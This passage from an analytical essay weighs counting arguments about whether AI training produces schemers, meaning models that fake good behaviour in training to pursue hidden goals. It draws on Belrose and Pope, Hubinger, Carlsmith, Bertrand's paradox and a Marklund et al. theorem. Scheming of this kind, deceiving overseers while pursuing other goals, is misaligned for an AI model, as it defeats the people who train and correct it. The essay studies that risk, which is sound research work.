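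According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments depend on the *principle of indifference*, which tells us to give all possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't happen", any event has a probability of 1/2. Dice land on each face equally often because manufacturers make them that way. A uniform distribution over the positions in which a die might come to rest would have dice standing on their corners.

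Michael Huemer defends a version of the principle of indifference that applies only to the variables that explain the others. This could justify indifference about goals, though not about behaviour, if an AI stores its goal in one place and uses a separate mechanism to pursue it. Belrose and Pope reply that training shapes behaviour directly, and that a "goal" is people's summary of the result. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

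The overfitting example is strong evidence against a uniform distribution over functions, but it doesn't establish such a low probability of scheming. Rejecting one measure leaves the fraction of schemers unknown, and any claim about that fraction, whether small or large, requires a measure.

### Functions, programs and parameters

Carlsmith cites Evan Hubinger as one source of the counting argument. Hubinger illustrates it with three kinds of believer. Christ has the same values as God, and there is essentially one way to have them. Martin Luther follows the Bible, which he could identify in several equivalent ways. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, behaves well because he expects to be punished otherwise. He can care about anything at all, so there are far more possible Pascals than Christs or Luthers.

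In reply to Belrose and Pope, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is unsound and said he had meant to count programs or parameter settings. In one version of his argument, a computer reads a program from an infinite tape on which each bit is independently 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. A program that needs k particular bits has probability 2^-k, because the bits after them can be anything.

This measure leads to the opposite conclusion about overfitting. Suppose a program that adds numbers takes 1,000 bits. The probability that a random tape begins with that program is 2^-1,000. A program that stores the answers instead has to contain 992 correct ones, and random bits produce those with probability about 2^-14,173. The stored-answer programs can do anything on the other problems, but this doesn't increase their total probability.

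Critics correctly objected that a distribution over infinite strings can't give every string the same positive probability, and that this one favours short programs. The coin measure is uniform in the sense that all initial segments of a given length are equally likely, but the distribution it induces on programs, and on the functions they compute, is far from uniform.

Schemers can benefit from the same arithmetic. As a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay explains, a specification that leaves the goal open can use whatever bits come next. Suppose a program that pursues its goal directly needs 1,000 bits, plus 50 bits to specify the goal its designers want. Suppose a schemer needs 30 extra bits for its strategy, but any goal will do. Schemers then have total probability 2^-1,030, about a million times that of the aligned program. If the strategy needs 60 extra bits instead, the aligned program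 is about a thousand times more likely than all the schemers together, even though the number of possible schemer goals is the same.

The comparison therefore depends on how much machinery scheming requires, on the programming language, and on whether slow programs count as less likely. The coin measure ignores running time, but a real network can do only a limited amount of computation for each answer. Carlsmith guesses that a schemer's extra reasoning counts against it more than its simpler goal counts in its favor.

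A measure on parameter settings is closer to how gradient descent works than a measure on programs read from a random tape. Developers know the distribution of the initial parameters, which solves part of the problem. Carlsmith reports evidence from Mingard that this distribution favours simple functions, and that training may roughly resemble sampling from it, restricted to settings that fit the data. If this is right, the fraction of schemers is a well-defined number. But no one has calculated it, and critics of the argument point out that non-schemers could easily be more common.

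### Bertrand's paradox

A LessWrong post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), compares the dispute to Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the probability that a *chord* (a straight line between two points of a circle) drawn at random is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, the chord is longer exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre.

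| How to choose the chord | Probability that it is longer | Density of its distance d from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Pick both endpoints uniformly on the circle | 1/3 | 2/(π√(1 − d²)) |
| Pick a radius, then a point uniformly along it, and draw the chord at right angles | 1/2 | 1 |
| Pick the midpoint uniformly inside the circle | 1/4 | 2d |

If the chord's two endpoints are chosen at random, the inscribed equilateral triangle can be rotated so that one endpoint is at a corner. The chord is then longer than the triangle's side if the other endpoint lands on the third of the circle between the opposite corners. If the chord's midpoint is chosen at random instead, the chord is longer if the midpoint lands in a central disc with half the circle's radius, which has a quarter of the area.

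Each of the three methods is uniform in some variable, and they give different fractions. But all three densities are positive for every d between 0 and 1, so the same sets of chords are null under all three. For instance, a chord passes through the centre with probability zero under each method. The two distributions over the fork's goals in the first section likewise gave different fractions but had the same null sets.

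The post concludes that "random" means nothing until we know something about the process that does the choosing. Unlike Belrose and Pope, it accepts that counting arguments provide some evidence, but it holds that this evidence gets weaker the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

### A count of measures

Defenders of the counting argument reply that the choice of measure hardly matters. One commenter on the post writes that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of "almost any such sample space", unless we put very specific information into it. The post's author calls this a counting argument about counting arguments. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay similarly says that AI systems end up with values different from ours under every measure that seems reasonable.

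The reply is correct, because this defence is itself an "almost all" claim, about probability distributions on goal space. Let A be a closed set of aligned goals that contains a ball. In the weak* topology, which the section on auctions used for priors, the set of distributions that give A a probability below 1% contains a nonempty open set. So does the set of distributions that give A a probability above 99%, so neither property is generic.

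Relative prevalence doesn't help either. Suppose we start with a distribution that gives A probability zero and mix every possible distribution into it with weight 0.005. The resulting distributions all give A a probability below 1%, and they form a shrunken copy of the whole space of distributions. Such a copy can't be finitely shy, so the set of distributions that give A a probability below 1% isn't negligible. The same argument, starting from a distribution that gives A probability one, shows that the set of distributions that favour alignment isn't negligible either.

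That leaves measuring a fraction of distributions, which requires a distribution over distributions. As in Bertrand's paradox, the result depends on how we divide the possibilities. Suppose we divide the goals into 1,000 regions, one of them aligned, and choose the 1,000 probabilities uniformly from all lists that sum to 1. The aligned region then gets less than 1% with probability 99.996%. If we instead divide the goals into only two regions, aligned and misaligned, and choose their probabilities in the same way, the aligned region gets less than 1% with probability 1%.

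The more promising part of the defence is that few distributions with short descriptions may single out the goals humans want, because stating those goals takes many bits. This argument replaces the uniform distribution with one that favours simplicity, which is a substantive, though common, assumption. But it applies to a process with no information about people, whereas developers train AI systems on human text and feedback.

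The post makes a related point about animals. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs reliably. Whether training selects as reliably for goals that are safe for humans is an empirical question. The commenter who defends counting offers admittedly invented numbers, which start at odds of 1 to 10^9,999 for a random network and end at perhaps 50% after training. The final estimate depends almost entirely on beliefs about training.

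A small change in training data can change which goal an agent learns. In a small experiment that a commenter on the essay describes, an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough for the agent to learn the intended goal, even though many strange goals would also have fitted the new data. A superintelligent schemer would be different, since it could fit any training data whatever its goal.

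### A formal version

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a theorem rather than an informal count. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores only outcomes, not how the agent brought them about. They claim that, under their conditions, "virtually any consequentialist objective induces catastrophic outcomes" if the agent is capable enough.

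The true reward function is a random variable, and the agent maximises a proxy for it. Performance is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold, which is at most the value achievable without any information. The theorem gives a lower bound on the bits of information about the true rewards that a proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. The word "virtually" doesn't refer to null or meager sets.

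In their simplest model, each outcome is independently safe with probability s, and the agent can bring about each one with probability p. A proxy that leads to a safe outcome with probability at least v must then contain at least

(1/p) · [v log₂(v/s) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − s))]

bits. The factor 1/p appears because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to identify safe ones for many different situations. With s = 0.001, v = 0.9 and p equal to one in a million, the minimum is about 8.5 million bits, or roughly a megabyte.

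For an AI that writes and runs software, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the proxy may need millions or billions of them. But the bracketed term in their formula measures how rare safe outcomes are, and it reaches a terabyte only if about 2^-8,000,000,000,000 of all outcomes are safe. The theorem therefore converts an assumption about the rarity of safe outcomes into a number of bits, and doesn't show that they are rare.

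The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one gives no information about the reward of another. In the addition problems, choosing each answer independently and uniformly is the same as choosing a function uniformly at random, and networks that learned to add from 992 examples did far better than this assumption allows. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version in which groups of similar outcomes share a reward. They argue that the factor 1/p can remain just as large in this version. Rewards are still independent between groups, however, so it doesn't cover a network that learns a general rule about what people want.

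### The verdicts

The table lists the claims about goals with the notion that each one needs.

| Claim | Notion it needs | Has anyone supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI won't have exactly the goal its designers want | Null or meager sets | Yes, but the claim holds for every other goal too |
| An AI's goal won't be close enough to the intended one | Fraction | No agreed measure or tolerance |
| Almost every reward function has a single optimal visit distribution from each state | Null sets | Yes, for rewards with a density |
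| A proxy and the true reward are almost certainly hackable | Null sets | Yes, for errors with a density, but this doesn't measure the harm |
| Most reward functions favour keeping options open | Counts within orbits | Yes, but training may favour some members of an orbit |
| Most high-reward models are schemers | Fraction of the models training could produce | No (Carlsmith treats the count as a loose approximation) |
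| Nearly every reasonable measure makes aligned goals rare | A measure on measures | No |
| A safe proxy needs an impractical amount of information | Probability distribution over true rewards | Yes, by assuming independent rewards and rare safe outcomes (Marklund and colleagues) |
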